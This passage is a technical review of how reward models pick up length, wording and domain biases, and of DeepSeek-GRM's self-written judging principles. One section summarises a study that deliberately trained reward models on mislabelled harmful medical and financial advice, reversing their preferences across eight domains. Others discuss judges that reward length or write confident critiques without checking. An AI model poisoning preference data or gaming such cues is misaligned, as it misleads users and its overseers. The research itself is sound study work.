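### Cues that reverse between domains

Suppose that 80 percent of a training set consists of chat pairs, in which the longer response wins 65 percent of the time. The other 20 percent are safety pairs, in which a brief refusal usually beats a detailed set of dangerous instructions, so the longer response wins only 20 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Over the whole set, the longer response wins

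0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 20% = 56%

of the time. A reward model that looked only at length, with one weight for all prompts, would therefore learn to prefer longer responses everywhere. A model with a separate weight for each domain would do much better:

| Rule | Accuracy on chat | Accuracy on safety | Accuracy overall | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| One length weight | 65% | 20% | 56% | 0.686 |
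| One length weight per domain | 65% | 80% | 68% | 0.618 |

The single weight is much less accurate than random guessing on safety. Using two weights lowers the Bradley-Terry loss about ten times as much, so the loss favors the conditional rule. If a network learns the single-weight rule instead, the cause must be how the network learns or what data it has.

A feature that identifies only the domain isn't enough, because it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels out. The network needs a feature that combines domain and length, such as "a long answer to a dangerous request". How fast it learns to use one depends partly on how common the domain is. If all weights start at zero, the initial push on a general length weight is half of 0.56 − 0.44, or 0.06. The push on a weight that applies to length only in safety prompts is half of 0.20 × (0.20 − 0.80), or −0.06, which is equally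 strong in the opposite direction. If safety pairs made up 5 percent of the data instead of 20, the pushes would be about 0.13 and −0.015, and the general length weight would initially change more than eight times as fast as the safety-specific one.

A network probably learns the conditional rule when prompts make the domain obvious, the smaller domain has enough pairs, and the base model already represents the right combination of features. It probably learns the general rule instead when the smaller domain is rare or its prompts resemble those of the larger one. This is conjecture from a toy model, and real language models have far richer features. Researchers could test it by varying the share of safety pairs while holding everything else fixed, then measuring the effect of length in each domain.

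*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), citing Singhal and others (2024), reports that the longer response is chosen in 56 to 63 percent of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. This amplification would make sense if length acts as a tie-breaker. When a reward model scores the content of two answers equally, even a small positive weight on length gives the longer one a higher reward every time, not just 56 to 63 percent of the time.

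Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the open dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2. It scored 87.6 percent on RM-Bench's Easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, and 42.4 percent on the Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong one. When they changed only the weight of each training pair, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The reliance on style must therefore have come at least partly from the balance of the data.

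As a side effect, the reweighting sharply reduced accuracy on prompts that sound alarming but deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs. Apparently, a few pairs can largely determine how a reward model treats a whole kind of prompt.

Length can also bias reward models in maths. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. They lengthened steps without changing the logic, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite the steps in more words, and the longer versions consistently scored higher. They also used a process reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems. Removing the part of the score due to length raised the share of correct picks from 44.8 to 49.2 percent and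 made the chosen solutions 44 percent shorter.

Process reward models also show length bias, even though they learn from labels that mark steps as right or wrong rather than from preference pairs, so preference training can't be the only source. None of these studies shows that length has opposite effects in different domains of a real dataset. A simple table of how often the longer response wins in each domain would show whether it does.

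### Objectives that conflict

A reward model has to express everything it has learned about a response in one score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a limitation of Bradley-Terry models, because a response can be safe but unhelpful, and the model has to trade safety against helpfulness to give it a single score.

A conditional rule can often satisfy both helpfulness and harmlessness, as when labellers always put harmlessness first on dangerous requests and helpfulness first on everything else. The harder case is when labellers apply different standards to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Half the labellers judge by helpfulness and choose the direct answer 90 percent of the time, while the other half judge by harmlessness and choose a refusal 90 percent of the time. Overall, each response wins half the time, so the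 best-fitting difference between their scores is zero.

More data from the same labellers would not help, even though each labeller in the example is consistent. On a test labelled only for harmlessness, this reward model would do no better than chance on such prompts. Some scalar reward models also score near chance on harmlessness, but nobody has shown that mixed standards are the cause.

The closest experiment, in *RM-OPD* (2026), covers maths, code and safety rather than helpfulness and harmlessness. It used generative judges, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B), and added training domains one at a time. Each score in the table is a percentage averaged over four test sets.

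| Training | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| A separate specialist for each domain | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths, code and safety | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| One model distilled from the three specialists | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |

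Adding safety to the mix raised the safety score by 19 points and lowered the maths score by 3. This could mean that the standards conflict, or only that maths took up a smaller share of the training. The last row is evidence against a deep conflict, because a single model of the same size, trained on the specialists' outputs, came within a point of them on maths and code and beat them on safety.

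This doesn't rule out a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Bradley-Terry models, where labellers may disagree about the same pair. A good test would be to collect separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for each pair, then compare a reward model trained on both kinds of label with two models trained on one kind each.

### Reliance on wording instead of meaning

Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model that learn from the same pairs with the same loss. An explicit reward model is the ordinary scalar kind, with an output layer that turns the language model's internal representation of the whole response into a number. An implicit reward model has no such layer. It computes the reward from the probabilities that the language model gives to the response:

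r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also produces an implicit reward model, r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the language model after training, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a fixed constant. The reward is high if training has made the response more probable.

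Explicit and implicit reward models generalise differently. In the theoretical analysis, which treats internal representations as fixed, a training step on an explicit model raises the score of an unseen response if its representation is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the responses share tokens (words or word fragments). Making "yes" more probable can make "certainly" less probable, even though they mean the same, because they are alternatives for the same place in a sentence.

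In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected ones disagreement ("My judgement: no"). Both kinds of model reached perfect accuracy on these responses. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models scored about 2 percent because they preferred the disagreeing response in almost every pair.

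The main experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each on 2,000 chat pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, and separately on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH. They then measured average accuracy, in percent, when the wording changed within a domain and when the domain changed.

| Training data | Test | Type of change | Explicit | Implicit |
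|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Wording | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | UltraFeedback, in French | Wording | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | Wording | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | RewardBench maths | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| Maths | RewardMATH | None | 97.1 | 97.2 |
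| Maths | RewardBench maths | Wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | UltraFeedback | Domain | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Maths | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Among the models trained on chat, explicit models score higher on average when only the wording changes (66.5 to 60.2), but implicit models score higher when the domain changes (72.0 to 62.1). A developer who tested only one kind of change would choose the model that does worse on the other.

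The advantage of implicit models in new domains may not be very general. It comes entirely from the two RewardBench sets, whose maths pairs have the formatting artefact with \boxed{}. On RewardMATH, the two kinds of model are tied. Implicit models trained on chat also did better on maths and code from RewardBench than on chat itself, which is suspicious. Razin and colleagues leave open the question of why implicit models sometimes do better.

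The most important result for domain bias is probably that both kinds of model, after training on maths alone, scored about 97 percent on maths and slightly below 50 percent on chat. The explicit model also scored 98.8 percent on maths pairs from another source, so it had learned something real about maths, but none of it carried over to chat. This shows directly that preference training on one domain can produce a reward model that is nearly perfect in that domain and no better than chance in another.

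Razin and colleagues found much the same problem in a simple generative reward model, which doesn't output a number directly but uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward, without writing any reasoning. After the same maths training, it scored 97.9 percent on maths and 54.0 percent on chat.

Explicit reward models are also sensitive to changes in wording. Those trained on chat lost 6.5 points when GPT-4.1 rephrased both responses. The researchers checked 40 of the rephrased responses by hand and found that 39 kept their meaning, though the rephrasing may have reduced real differences in writing quality.

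### Preferences that spread

*RM-OPD* found two mild examples of spreading when it trained a judge on maths alone. The judge's code score rose by almost 6 points and its safety score fell by almost 4. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) produced a much stronger example by deliberately training reward models on bad advice.

They started from two strong scalar reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and its counterpart built on Qwen3-8B. For each, they prepared 1,000 preference pairs from a single domain, either medical or financial. Each pair had one response with sound advice and one with plausible but harmful advice, and they labelled the harmful one as chosen. In one pair, a parent asks about a two-year-old's first seizure. The chosen response advises against going to the emergency department, while the rejected one says a doctor should see the child that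 day.

The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so a model could not score well by recognising the style of the training data. As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was chosen. They also used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language model that the Llama reward model was built from, on the same harmful pairs.

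The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model preferred the harmful response.

| Test domain | Reward model, medical training | Reward model, financial training | Reward model, politeness control | Language model, untrained | Language model, medical training | Language model, financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 86 | 98 | 9 | 34 | 69 | 77 |
| Financial | 83 | 100 | 3 | 13 | 43 | 64 |
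| Home and DIY safety | 100 | 100 | 11 | 15 | 56 | 60 |
| Legal | 97 | 100 | 13 | 15 | 70 | 77 |
| Medical | 99 | 97 | 22 | 16 | 69 | 62 |
| Relationships | 55 | 90 | 2 | 47 | 79 | 80 |
| Sports | 95 | 98 | 10 | 32 | 77 | 77 |
| Technology and security | 86 | 98 | 6 | 26 | 72 | 73 |
| All | 87.6 | 97.6 | 9.5 | 24.8 | 66.8 | 71.2 |

(Another table in the paper gives the financial reward model's total as 95.5, which doesn't match its domain scores.)

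Before this training, the reward model preferred the sound advice in all 799 pairs. Afterwards it preferred the harmful advice in every domain, although its result on relationships after medical training was close to 50 percent. The Qwen reward model gave similar results, with totals of 91.5 and 95.7 percent.

The language models changed less. With the Qwen language model, DPO raised the preference for harmful advice only from 22.5 percent to about 30. Llama was an exception on relationships, where the language model preferred harmful advice more often than the reward model did after medical training (79 percent against 55), though it had started at 47 percent. The two kinds of model aren't fully comparable, because a language model "prefers" a response here when it gives it a higher probability per token, which isn't the same as recommending it. Puri and Prakash also had the DPO-trained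 Llama model answer open-ended questions, and found no misaligned answers among 800.

One explanation comes from the internal representation at the last token, which a scalar reward model uses to compute its score. In the original Llama reward model, the representations of sound and harmful answers to the same prompt were about 28 degrees apart. After fine-tuning, they were only about 4 degrees apart, both in the politeness control and in the two models trained on harmful advice. The average score gap shrank from 37 points to about 3. In the control, the sound answers still scored slightly higher. In the two models trained on harmful advice, a further shift of about a degree made the harmful answers score higher.

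Most of the compression had happened by step 10 of the 63 training steps, when the Llama reward models still preferred harmful advice in only 3 to 8 percent of pairs. Puri and Prakash point out that the experiment doesn't show that the compression is necessary for the reversal. It is therefore plausible but unproven that narrow training of any kind leaves a reward model with such small margins that a few bad pairs can reverse its preferences.

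An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this. The Llama reward models lost only about 5 points overall on RewardBench 2, and their Safety scores fell from 96.3 to 89.8 and 85.3. The spread of the scores they assigned shrank at least threefold in every domain. On Safety, it shrank 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as in the control, so the fine-tuning also changed the relative scale of different domains.

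The modest loss on RewardBench 2's Safety prompts suggests that the models had learned something narrower than a general preference for harmful answers. All eight domains in the main test use the same kind of advice-seeking question and the same kind of subtly bad answer, so they may be less distinct than they appear. The control is also flawed because its politer answers are longer and contain more hedging. Many of the harmful answers in the test set also contain more hedging than the sound ones, which may explain why the control scored some of them higher.

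Still, the experiment shows that 1,000 pairs from one domain can reverse a reward model's preferences in seven others, even when the model learned from 26 million pairs. The original models made no mistakes on these pairs, so scalar reward models can judge some kinds of harm very well, and a scalar output can't be the whole reason that others do badly on harmlessness. The experiment didn't test whether ordinary, correctly labelled data have a similar effect, for example by spreading caution from safety to programming.

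### Missing knowledge

A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. If one response gives 2 as the value of an integral, another gives 3, and neither shows its steps, the judge more or less has to work out the integral. Training on preference pairs teaches a model which answers people choose, but a few thousand pairs are unlikely to teach it calculus.

Judging a solution doesn't strictly require the ability to produce one. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each link exists and that no point repeats. They trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes through networks of ten points. On new networks,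 the explicit models picked the valid route 98.0 percent of the time and the implicit models 99.3 percent. But the implicit models produced no valid routes when the researchers used them as language models and asked for one.

This result depends on the task. A judge can check a proposed route, or the answer "91 is 7 times 13", using only what is written. It needs more than that to check a bare final answer, or a program with a subtle bug unless it can run the program or trace what it does. Missing knowledge should therefore matter most where checking an answer takes nearly as much work as producing one.

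The code results in the five-model comparison fit this account, since DeepSeek-GRM judged pairs of programs well only when it had the correct answer as a reference. Qwen-based reward models may likewise have done better on maths in Malik and colleagues' experiments because their base model knew more maths. Nobody has tested this by changing what a base model knows while keeping its preference data the same.

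## How does a judge that writes its own principles work?

A preference pair shows which response a labeller chose, but not the standard behind the choice. An ordinary reward model has to infer that standard, and it may learn to reward length or formatting instead. One remedy is to state the standard as written principles. At first, developers wrote these principles themselves. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a judge to write its own for each prompt.

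### Principles written by people

An early example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke good conduct into 23 short rules and had human raters look for violations of one rule at a time. They then trained a model that takes a rule and a conversation and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule.

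Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used no human labels for harm. A language model reads a request, two responses and a principle from a short list, then picks the response that fits the principle better. Its choices become training pairs for an ordinary preference model. One aim was to get rid of the evasive answers that Anthropic's earlier assistant gave. Another was to make the objective faster to change, by editing the list and rerunning the training instead of collecting new human labels.

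OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) turns written rules into a numerical score. For requests that the model should refuse, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a short apology that says the model can't help, takes off a point for each fault, such as a judgemental remark, and gives 1 point to anything containing forbidden content. The researchers used rankings of this kind to fit a separate safety reward, which they added to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The fitting matters because the two scores need compatible scales. If the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer 10 points more than a refusal, a safety reward that favours the refusal by 3 points still leaves the dangerous answer with the higher total.

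In all three projects, people wrote the principles in advance, and the principles were mostly about safety and conduct. This is manageable for one domain, but a judge meant for every domain would also need criteria for haiku, tax questions and sorting functions. A list short enough to write by hand would probably be too vague to settle many of these cases.

### Do principles help at all?

Before training anything, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles improve a judge's accuracy. They ran two language models on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with difficult conversational pairs, under three conditions: without principles, with principles the model had written itself, and with "filtered" principles. To get the filtered principles, they had GPT-4o write principles and scores several times per item and kept the principles that led to the right verdict.

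| Judge | No principles | Own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that good principles help, and that a model needs training to write them reliably. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so GPT-4o's gain of 1.7 points amounts to about eight pairs. The filter also used the test items' correct labels, which no judge has in practice. GPT-4o barely improved even with that advantage, so its verdicts probably depend much more on how it applies a principle than on which principle it has.

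Gemma's gains are substantial. The principles it wrote itself, without using the labels, added 4.9 points. Filtered principles added another 4.0 points, which may come from using the labels to select them, from having a stronger model write them, or both.

### What DeepSeek-GRM reads and writes

The method that came out of this is Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT). It makes writing principles part of the judging itself, so one model with one set of weights θ does both:

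principles ~ p_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ)

critique and scores ~ r_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ, principles)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the responses. The symbol ~ means that the model samples the text, so a second run can produce different principles and different scores.

DeepSeek's model card for the released version includes the judge's full instructions, which are less open-ended than the method's name suggests. They begin with four general criteria written by people: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The judge then writes three lines. In the first, it adds criteria specific to the prompt and gives each a weight. In the second, it compares the responses, and in the third, it scores each response with a whole number from 1 to 10.

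None of the four general criteria covers harm. A refusal of a dangerous request would score badly on instruction adherence and level of detail, so the judge can prefer it only by adding a criterion or drawing on what the base model learned about safety. Level of detail also rewards longer answers in every domain, though the relevance criterion partly offsets this. Detail is a general cue that works in some domains and misleads in others, but here people wrote it into the instructions.

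According to the model card, the judge also tends to write short, fixed principles for simple prompts with only two responses, but its principles become more detailed and varied when the prompt is complex or there are four or more responses. Since most test sets for reward models consist of pairs, many of DeepSeek-GRM's published results may come from the setting in which its principles vary least.

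The principles may not fully explain a score, for two reasons. First, the judge states weights for its principles, but the final score doesn't have to equal the weighted average, so a judge could write sensible principles and then score by some other standard. Second, although DeepSeek-GRM counts as a pointwise judge, it reads all the responses together and compares them, so an average answer might get a 7 next to a poor one and a 5 next to an excellent one.

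### Stage one: rejective fine-tuning

SPCT has two training stages. The first teaches the judge the format by showing it good examples, which the researchers produced as follows.

1. Take a prompt whose best response is known from a preference dataset.
2. Have an existing language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write principles, a critique and scores for it several times.
3. Discard every judgement that gives the wrong verdict. If all the judgements are right, discard the item as too easy.
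4. Fine-tune the judge on what remains.

This procedure would leave out items so hard that the language model almost never gets them right, so the researchers also used hinted sampling, in which the instructions reveal the best response and the model writes one judgement to match. They still threw out hinted judgements with the wrong verdict.

Hints provide training examples for hard items, but a model that already knows the winner can skip working out why it wins. Liu and colleagues found that hinted critiques sometimes took this shortcut, especially in reasoning tasks. A model can write "Response A is correct, as its calculation shows" without checking the calculation, so hinted examples could teach a judge to sound sure about maths without teaching it to check any. DeepSeek-GRM later turned out to be weak in these same domains, though nobody has shown that the hints caused the weakness.

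According to the model card, this stage used 186,000 filtered judgements and 1,070,000 examples of general instruction data. The second stage used 237,000 items. The preference data came from public sources such as UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2-Preference and the Skywork collection, along with maths problems from MATH.

### Stage two: reinforcement learning by rule

In the second stage, the judge writes its own judgements and a rule rewards or punishes each one. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the scores that it gives to n responses, and let j be the response that the dataset marks as best. The reward for the judgement is

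- +1 if n ≥ 2 and S_j > S_i for every other response i,
- +1 if n = 1 and S₁ equals the known correct score,
- −1 otherwise.

Suppose the third of four responses is the best. Scores of 6, 5, 8 and 2 receive +1, and so do scores of 2, 6, 8 and 5, because the order of the other three doesn't matter. Scores of 8, 5, 8 and 2 receive −1, because a tie for first place counts as a failure.

For two or more responses, this rule, like the Bradley-Terry loss, does not make a 7 for a poem mean the same as a 7 for a proof. DeepSeek-GRM has some protection against this that scalar reward models lack. Its scale has fixed ends, and its instructions describe what each band of scores means. Single responses with a known correct score also provide an absolute target. It is an open question whether these features make scores comparable across domains.

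The rewards feed into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same input. Each output gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If three judgements out of four are right, the rewards are +1, +1, +1 and −1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right judgement gets an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the item. It therefore learns very little from domains in which it is always wrong.

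Training can also teach the judge to rely on spurious cues in domains where it guesses, as can happen with a scalar reward model. Suppose the judge can't tell which of two programs works. About half of its judgements will be right by luck, and training will make those judgements more likely, along with the reasons the judge gave for them. Over many items, most of these effects cancel out, but they don't for a cue that correlates with the correct label, such as program length. If shorter programs are more often correct, the judge can learn to prefer them, and it could even justify that preference with a principle about concise code.

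Several later projects try to fix this by rewarding more than the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measures how much the judge's critiques overlap with critiques that people wrote. *EnGRICH* (2026) also learns from human critiques. If every judgement in a group reaches the wrong verdict, the judge would learn nothing from that item, so it rewrites one of the judgements with the help of a reference rubric. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge proposes its own rubric but learns from a copy of itself that has seen an expert's rubric.

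SPCT also uses the same kind of drift penalty that developers use when training a policy. The penalty keeps the output in the right format, since the rule gives no separate reward for format, and it also matters for domain bias. When Liu and colleagues set it too low, the judge collapsed on some subsets of the test sets. The stable coefficient was 0.08.

This is some of the paper's clearest evidence about domain bias, though it has little to do with principles. The rule gives the same reward for a correct verdict in any domain, so the judge can raise its average reward by improving on common kinds of items while getting worse on rare ones. The penalty limits this by keeping the judge close to a model with broader abilities. Without such a constraint, a judge that writes its own principles can evidently become uneven across domains.

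### Voting, and a second model to filter the votes

Because each run can produce different principles, the researchers sample k judgements and add up the scores. The total for response i is

S*_i = S_{i,1} + S_{i,2} + … + S_{i,k}

where S_{i,m} is the score that response i gets in judgement m. They shuffle the responses before each run so that the judge can't consistently favour the first one. Summing also gives finer scores. One judgement allows 10 different values, while the sum of three can take any of 28 values from 3 to 30, which makes ties less common.

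Here is an invented example of three judgements of the two answers about whether 91 is prime. Response A correctly says that 91 is 7 times 13, and response B says in a warm tone that 91 is prime.

| Judgement | Principles, with weights | Score for A | Score for B | Meta score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correctness 70%, clarity 30% | 8 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Friendliness 50%, detail 50% | 3 | 9 | 0.2 |
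| 3 | Explanation 60%, correctness 40% | 7 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Sum of all three | | 18 | 19 | |
| Sum of 1 and 3 | | 15 | 10 | |

Response B wins the plain vote by 19 to 18, although two of the three judgements prefer A. A majority vote would have correctly chosen A. The plain vote sums the scores, so it gives more weight to judgements with a large gap between the two scores. Judgement 2 has the largest gap because it applies the standards of friendly chat to an arithmetic question.

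The last column of the table comes from a second model, the meta reward model, which is there to catch such judgements. It is a scalar reward model that reads the prompt, the responses and one complete judgement, then estimates the probability q that the judgement is right. Its training data are past judgements with a label c, which is 1 if the judgement met the success condition and 0 if it didn't. Training minimises

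−[c · ln(q) + (1 − c) · ln(1 − q)]

The loss is much larger when a confident estimate is wrong. If the meta model gives a bad judgement a 0.9 probability of being good, the loss is 2.30, compared with 0.11 for the same estimate on a good judgement. When the judge is in use, the meta model scores all k judgements, and only the best half go into the sum. In the example, half of three rounds up to two, so judgement 2 is dropped and A wins by 15 to 10.

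These are the results on the four test sets, as the model card gives them:

| Method | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Sum of 8 | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| Sum of 32 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues also report a lower baseline of 67.9, the average score for one randomly sampled judgement. The 69.9 in the table comes from greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next word or word fragment. The full procedure therefore gains 4.9 points over a randomly sampled judgement and 2.9 over a greedy one. The 2.9-point gain is the fairer comparison for a developer deciding whether to generate 32 judgements instead of one, because greedy decoding is the better way to produce a single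 judgement.

Plain voting adds little outside RewardBench. Going from one judgement to 32 adds 0.6 to 0.7 points on each of the other three test sets. That makes sense if most mistakes are systematic, because a judge that can't find the bug in a program will usually miss it in all 32 judgements.

The meta model helps more in some domains than in others. Compared with summing all 32 sampled scores, it adds 2.8 points on PPE Correctness, 1.9 each on RewardBench and PPE Preference, and 0.6 on RMB. The gain is largest on PPE Correctness, where answers are verifiably right or wrong and scalar reward models are strong, and smallest on RMB, where scalar models are weak. Since the meta model is itself scalar, part of the gain may come from the usual strengths of scalar models.

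The meta model also makes the system's performance more even across test sets. After subtracting each test set's mean in the five-model comparison, the range across test sets is 9.0 for a single judgement, 9.1 for the sum of 32, and 6.9 with the meta model. On this measure, combining a generative judge with a scalar one did more to reduce domain bias than generating extra principles. The Bradley-Terry model from the same comparison still scores higher on PPE Correctness, with 66.7 against 63.2.

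DeepSeek had used voting before SPCT. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, judged its own answers to open-ended questions during training. On RewardBench it scored 87.0 with one judgement and 89.6 with a majority vote of six. The vote added 4.9 points in Reasoning, 2.8 in Chat Hard, 2.5 in Safety and nothing in Chat, where the score was already 96.9. So voting can help a good deal with reasoning when the model is right more often than not.

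### Do the principles reduce domain bias?

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures what changes. The averages below cover the same four test sets, with one judgement per item.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 |
| Without writing principles | 67.5 |
| Without the filtered judgements from stage one | 68.7 |
| Stage one only | 68.8 |
| Stage one only, without the filtered judgements | 66.1 |
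| Stage one only, without general instruction data | 63.3 |

A judge scores 2.4 points higher when it writes principles. Reinforcement learning adds 1.1 points to a judge trained on the filtered judgements and 2.6 points to one that wasn't, so it can provide much of the benefit of that training by itself. Leaving out the general instruction data, which contain ordinary tasks and no judgements, lowers the score the most, by 5.5 points. This fits the idea that a judge needs broad competence first.

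The 2.4 points are an average, and domain bias depends on how the effect varies across test sets. Without principles, accuracy drops by 4.0 points on RewardBench and by 1.6 to 1.9 points on each of the other three. Principles therefore help most on the test set where the judge already scores highest. If they mainly corrected a mismatch between domains, they ought to help most where the judge is weakest. The range after subtracting the means is about 9 points with or without principles.

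The same thing is clearer on RMB. DeepSeek-GRM scores 69.0 there, against 57.9 for the Bradley-Terry model, and this lead is the main reason to think that DeepSeek-GRM suffers less from domain bias. Yet the version that writes no principles still scores 67.1, which keeps more than four-fifths of the lead. Most of the advantage that generative judges have on RMB therefore comes from something other than the principles, perhaps the written critique or the training on DeepSeek-V2.5's judgements.

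The principles improve the judge in every domain, which is useful in itself, and they reduce its largest shortfall below the means from about 4.4 points to 2.7. The ablation may also understate their value, because the judge's instructions already contain four general criteria. If the ablated version kept those criteria, the experiment measured only what extra, prompt-specific principles add.

In Liu and colleagues' results, voting helps only slightly more with principles than without them. Summing eight judgements instead of using one adds 0.7 points with principles (69.9 to 70.6) and 0.5 without them (67.5 to 68.0). This gives little support to their suggestion that varied principles make voting more effective by letting the judge look at a response from more angles.

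The comparison with LLM-as-a-Judge, the pairwise generative model among the five, doesn't isolate the effect of principles either, because according to the model card, that model also went through SPCT and writes principles. Its average of 67.8 is instead evidence about how pairwise judging compares with pointwise judging. It is almost the same as the 67.5 of the pointwise judge without principles, which suggests that scoring format matters about as much as principles do.

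Removing the MATH problems from the training data had a much larger effect on Chat Hard, where accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4%, or by about 36 of its 456 pairs. One possible reason maths data matters so much for conversation is that many Chat Hard pairs set a good answer against one that reads well but misses the point of the request, and maths problems train a judge to check an answer before rating it highly. The MATH data may also have helped because it includes single responses with a known correct score, which require the judge to assess an answer without comparing it to another. An experiment with single-response data from another domain could distinguish between these explanations. In either case, preferences and skills that carry over from one domain to another can improve a judge's accuracy as well as reduce it.

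### What a reference answer adds

DeepSeek-GRM scores lowest on the PPE Correctness test set. When Liu and colleagues gave the judge a correct answer to compare with, its accuracy there rose from 59.8 to 91.6 percent, a gain many times larger than any from principles or voting.

Writing good principles doesn't give a judge the knowledge it needs to apply them. For example, any language model can write "The program must return the right output for every input", which is an excellent principle for judging code, but to apply it the judge has to work out what the program does.

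A reference has limited use in practice, though. No judge is needed where a program can check the result. References are more useful where the right answer is known but can take many forms. An example is a paragraph explaining why a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, which a simple rule can't compare with a reference answer. Even with a reference, the judge gets 8.4 percent of the pairs wrong, and a higher share of the code pairs.

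### Cost and known weaknesses

Speed is the first limitation that Liu and colleagues list. If a training step uses 512 prompts with 32 judgements each, the judge has to generate 16,384 critiques before the policy can be updated once, and the meta model has to process them all. Running the judgements in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Besides the weakness on verifiable tasks, they acknowledge that the judge sometimes weights its principles badly, which can spoil an otherwise sound judgement. Suppose the judge correctly gives the answer "No, 91 is 7 times 13" 10 points for correctness and 4 for tone, and gives the warm but false answer 1 and 9. With a weight of 70 percent on correctness, the true answer wins 8.2 to 3.4. With 30 percent, it loses 5.8 to 6.6, even though every statement in the critique is the same. Stating a conflict between objectives therefore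 doesn't remove it, but a reader can at least see how the judge settled it.

DeepSeek has released two versions of the judge, with 16 and 27 billion parameters. The smaller one has a different base model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and averaged 65.2 percent over five test sets in an outside test, *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026). In its model card, DeepSeek recommends DeepSeek-V3 for production use instead of either version, because it is far larger and has newer training data. DeepSeek suggests using the released judges to provide rewards for tasks whose answers no rule can check. It warns that they perform worse on prompts that need a lot of reasoning or outside facts, and advises using a rule-based checker for those.

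## What other designs fit the criteria to the task?

DeepSeek-GRM reads the responses, writes criteria for them, and applies those criteria using only what it learned in training. Other designs change each of these steps. A user may state the criteria, or the judge may write them before it sees any response. Some judges also solve the problem themselves or search for evidence before they decide.

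### Criteria stated by the user

The right standard can depend on the application as well as the domain. A customer-service chatbot should probably be brief and a research assistant thorough, even when both get the same question. A scalar reward model has one standard built into its weights, so a developer who wants a different one has to collect new preference pairs and retrain it. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative judge that takes the standard as an input. The user writes a principle, and the judge scores and ranks a list of responses by how well they follow it.

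The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 of them for training:

1. Language models answer a prompt, each trying to follow a given principle.
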